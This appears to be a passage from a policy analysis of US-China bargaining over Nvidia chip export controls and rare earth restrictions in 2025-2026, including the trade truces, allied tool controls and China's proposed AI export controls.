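The idea that trade discourages conflict assumes that both sides would suffer if trade stopped. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why one side may suffer far more. Economic networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with many more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can exploit that position. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut an adversary out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

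The American chip controls use a chokepoint. The January rule also works partly like a panopticon, because it requires sellers to tell the US government who will use the chips and where. Beijing expressed a fear of the same kind of monitoring when it warned about backdoors in the H20.

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in smartphones, electric car motors and guided missiles. It does more than 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing, according to the encyclopedia article *Weaponized interdependence*.

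Cutting off rare earths does damage sooner than cutting off chips. A car factory uses up rare earth magnets every day and may have to stop within weeks if deliveries end. An AI company that loses its supply of chips can keep using the ones it has for years, though it will fall further behind companies that can buy new ones. Rare earths therefore give more leverage in a short trade dispute, and a government facing factory shutdowns may give up chip controls, which take longer to have an effect, to get deliveries resumed.

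### What each side gave in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 China restricted rare earth exports in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). Washington halted H20 sales the same month. By July it had allowed them again, though whether China conceded anything in return is disputed.

A *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted as *La economia global dejo de integrarse* (2025), reports that American officials acknowledged making concessions on semiconductor controls so that China would ease rare earth restrictions that were crippling American carmakers. It lists two concessions, renewed sales of the H20 and of American chip design software. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.

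Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, disagrees. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* the day after the H200 announcement in December 2025, he said that Washington had released the H20 without any Chinese request. Both accounts could be right if American negotiators included the H20 in a package without being asked. In that case, the H20 was worth little to Beijing, which soon discouraged companies from buying it, and the design software was probably the more valuable part. Each government was also largely giving back what it had withheld a few months earlier.

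The dispute escalated again that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, notes that China's commerce ministry responded ten days later. Its new controls covered rare earths, batteries and superhard materials, and some applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. At the end of October, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. The truce suspended the newest rare earth controls and the United States' ownership rule, but left China's April controls in place.

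The H200 announcement came several weeks after Busan. Doshi pointed out that China had already agreed to buy soybeans and ease mineral exports by then, so the H200 could not have been a concession made in exchange for either. He attributed the decision mainly to lobbying inside and outside the administration.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May 2026 summit in Beijing also does not mention AI chips, though it lists agreements on aircraft and farm goods and a Chinese promise to address rare earth shortages. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, although Jensen Huang was in Beijing for the summit.

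Chip exports were expected to come up when Xi visited Washington in September, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Hosts Xi Jinping At White House* (2026). The outcomes listed in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) include coal, tariffs and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no agreement on chips.

| Date | What the United States gave | What China gave | AI chips |
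|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Renewed sales of chip design software | Easier rare earth exports | H20 sales reopened, possibly as part of the deal |
| October 2025, Busan | Lower tariffs, suspension of the ownership rule | Suspension of the newest rare earth controls, soybean purchases | No change |
| December 2025 | Promise of H200 sales | Nothing announced in return | H200 decision |
| May 2026, Beijing | Tariffs no higher than agreed at Busan | 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods, a promise on rare earths | Not discussed, according to Greer |
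| September 2026, Washington | Two more months of the truce | Two more months of the truce, at least 10 million tonnes of coal | No agreement announced |

The only Chinese concession with a plausible link to chip sales is therefore the easing of rare earth exports in the summer of 2025, which may have been tied to the H20. The Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s around the time of the Beijing summit, possibly as a gesture of goodwill. Nobody has identified anything that China gave for the H200, though governments don't publish everything they agree on.

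Even the rare earth concession was incomplete. The Express Tribune reported that China's summary of the May summit left out rare earths. In September the White House was still working towards "appropriate levels" of shipments. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, had called rare earths and critical minerals the real test of the May agreements, because buying aircraft and farm goods is much simpler.

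Washington might still win concessions in future talks by offering chips. But it can't expect much in return for H200s while Beijing is keeping about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. Beijing would probably concede more for Blackwell chips, but those are the ones opponents least want the US to sell.

### Whether chip sales make conflict costlier

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 came to $2.4 billion, about one-seventh of the value of the farm goods China promised to buy each year. Losing those chip sales would hardly affect either country's decisions in a crisis. Selling two million H200s would bring in $50 billion to $60 billion, more than China spends on American farm goods, and would create a real business interest in good relations.

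Supporters can make a stronger version of this argument about Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there, and a war would probably stop production. American AI companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, while Chinese companies would lose much less because they increasingly rely on Huawei and SMIC. Large, regular sales of Nvidia chips to China would give Chinese companies more to lose from a war.

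But this requires Beijing to let Chinese companies depend on chips made in Taiwan, which it has been trying to avoid. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that China buys foreign technology to learn from it and later build its own. If so, China would have less to lose from a war as Huawei improved, but it would keep the computing power from earlier sales. Michael Horowitz, a military technology specialist at the Council, thinks the H200s would help China's military use AI within the next few years, a period when he considers a conflict over Taiwan a serious risk. Larger sales could therefore give China more to lose from a war while also making its military more capable. Both effects are hard to measure, and sales so far have been too small to have had much of either.

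The two governments are also maintaining trade in other goods without settling the chip dispute. The Board of Trade they created in May covers only non-sensitive goods, and in September they were still working on mutual tariff cuts for about $30 billion of them. A complete economic break would hurt both countries badly whether or not Nvidia sold H200s to China.

### Whether sales prevent retaliation

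There is little sign that chip sales restrained Beijing from imposing its own restrictions. China announced rare earth controls in October 2025, three months after Washington had reopened H20 sales. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman tied the controls partly to the new American ownership rule, which affected thousands of companies. Permission to buy the H20 evidently did not make up for that rule.

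China added ten American organizations to its export control list in June 2026, about a month after Washington cleared the first H200 buyers. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names several drone and defence companies among them. On 5 August Beijing also tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s that month.

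These measures had their own causes, and Beijing might have done more if Washington had banned the H200. Still, they show that selling chips doesn't protect the United States from Chinese restrictions in general. At most, sales remove one possible reason for retaliation. The American rule on renting, issued in November 2026, should be a better test because it directly reduces the computing power available to Chinese companies.

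Tariffs also seem to matter more to Beijing than permission to buy chips. They provoked the original rare earth controls, and both governments discussed them at every summit. Keeping tariffs stable would probably do more to prevent Chinese retaliation than selling H200s.

### Whether concessions invite more demands

Opponents object to including security controls in trade talks at all. Once Beijing learns that Washington will relax a control under pressure, it has a reason to apply more pressure. Doshi thinks this happened in 2025. Washington backed down when China restricted rare earths in the spring, and China restricted them again in the autumn, just before the Busan meeting.

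Beijing had probably prepared its controls before the American ownership rule and was waiting for an occasion to announce them. It responded ten days after the rule, which suggests simple retaliation, but six announcements, with rules reaching into other countries, would be hard to draft in that time. Doshi may therefore be right that events in the spring had encouraged Beijing.

Doshi and Horowitz, like McGuire, expected China to hold out for better chips than the H200. Washington has not offered any so far, so one concession does not automatically lead to another. The risk of further concessions is greater when a Chinese restriction is doing immediate damage to American factories, because American negotiators then have less time to hold out.

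Trump was willing to bargain away technology controls before the AI boom. Doshi recalls that Trump offered in his first term to lift restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, partly to protect a trade deal. Chinese officials therefore had reason to regard American technology controls as negotiable well before the H20.

### What the sales mean for allied controls

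Many of the chipmaking tools that export controls keep from China come from American allies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment.

At the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, McGuire described how Washington won the allies' support for restricting sales of chipmaking tools to China. When American officials first asked, the allies replied that China would then buy finished chips from American companies, so their own toolmakers would lose sales to Nvidia. The United States restricted its own chip sales to China in October 2022 and only then reached agreements with the allies.

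H200 sales revive the original complaint. A Dutch official could fairly ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia sells to China and the US government takes a 25 percent cut. South Korea could raise a similar objection about high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung are not allowed to sell it to Huawei, but Nvidia can sell China H200s that each contain six stacks of it. The Korean companies do, however, get paid for supplying Nvidia.

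There is little evidence that allies have acted on this complaint. Horowitz said he would be nervous about whether allies would keep restricting their tools, but neither he nor McGuire cited a Dutch or Japanese official who had threatened to relax controls. The European Commission study described earlier found that other countries' equipment exports to China rose, which shows how much foreign toolmakers can gain from American restrictions. But that rise came long before the H200 decision, so it doesn't show how they responded to American sales.

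The Netherlands and Japan also have their own reasons to keep controls. They may fear Chinese competitors or military uses of the chips, and the Dutch government had a separate dispute with Beijing in late 2025. If they relaxed their controls, the United States could claim authority over many of the tools because they contain American technology. McGuire thinks this would work legally but would be unpopular and hard to reconcile with the chip sales.

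China uses up a shipment of chips within several years, but a better lithography machine can produce chips for a decade or more. Even a small chance of weakening the tool controls would therefore matter more than a few billion dollars of revenue from H200 sales. Washington could reduce that chance by agreeing on any sales with its allies in advance, though the sales would then take longer to arrange.

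### Why reversals weaken both strategies

The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called the H200 approval the "latest pendulum swing" in American policy. Since April 2025, Washington has halted H20 sales, allowed them again, refused to allow B30A sales, approved H200 sales, and restricted renting chips abroad. This sequence makes both selling and withholding chips less effective, though each decision had defenders.

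Selling chips to China is supposed to keep Chinese companies on American technology. But if a company thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that Washington will stop its supply, the chance that supply will last three years is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. A company planning a large data centre would be foolish to rely on those odds, even if it preferred the American chip. In *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua says that Chinese companies are strengthening their plans for alternative suppliers. The article appeared in a state-owned newspaper that favours this shift, but DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips also suggests that it is happening.

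Withholding chips works best if Beijing expects the controls to last. Otherwise it can wait for Washington to reverse them, or press it to do so. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that China has learned that Washington will back down "under pressure or for expedience", which weakens later controls. She adds that the American restrictions pushed China to develop its own export controls, so Washington now has less leverage and faces an opponent better able to retaliate.

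Reversals also weaken Washington's bargaining position. A threat to stop sales influences Beijing only if Beijing expects sales to stop when China misbehaves and to continue when it doesn't. Halting H20 sales gave Beijing reason to doubt that good behavior would keep sales going, because the chip was within the published limits. Resuming sales three months later made the threat to stop them less credible. The ownership rule that Washington issued in September 2025 then gave Beijing reason to doubt that a chip sale meant restraint elsewhere.

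Horowitz thinks Trump believes that uncertainty helps him get better deals, and a rival who can't predict the next move may be more careful. But several years of uncertainty also give China time to prepare by stockpiling chips and memory and funding domestic production.

A fixed rule would solve part of the problem. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, told Semafor in August 2025 that the government needed set parameters for what rivals could buy, with regular reviews, so that it would not have to decide "chip by chip". The ceilings in the January 2026 rule were a step in that direction, but officials still approve each licence and can change the ceilings. McGuire mentioned another reported idea, to release each chip to China 18 months after its launch. Under that rule, China could have bought Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, by the middle of 2026. Buyers would like the certainty,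 but Washington would have little left to bargain with, since China could get every chip by waiting.

### China's proposed controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

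The bans would cover core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Exports of models that have at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading capabilities could need approval, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above the size threshold and DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below it. The draft would also restrict some designs for AI and memory chips.

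The exemptions are wide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Already published technology would be exempt, which should cover the weights of Kimi K3. New open-source exports and Chinese-run computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

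Some observers connect the draft to the rivalry with Washington. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that the United States might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft was a response to Western countries' own technology rules. A recent American example came in June, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models, a restriction it later lifted.

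The commerce ministry denies that the proposed restrictions target any country. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry says that China has revised this catalogue regularly since 2001 and wants to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious code. A government planning to retaliate might say the same, but other facts support the ministry. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes an earlier revision of the catalogue, covering technologies in which China was also strong. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. According to Trivium China, the priorities Beijing was weighing at that point included model competitiveness and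 security risk.

A country that retaliates usually names the offence, so that the other side knows what to withdraw. The ministry did this in October 2025, when it linked its rare earth controls to the American ownership rule. The 2026 draft contains no such demand, and it would do little immediate harm to American companies, which could still use Chinese models online and download those already published. Beijing appears to be acting independently, though American controls probably influenced it by showing how a country can use technology exports as a tool of policy.

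If so, more H200 sales would be unlikely to make Beijing drop the draft. But such motives are hard to establish from outside. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether China cut rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 as coercion or as planned industrial policy. The talks over the truce, which now runs until about January 2027, may provide better evidence. An offer to suspend the AI controls in exchange for American chips would suggest that Beijing had wanted something to bargain with all along.
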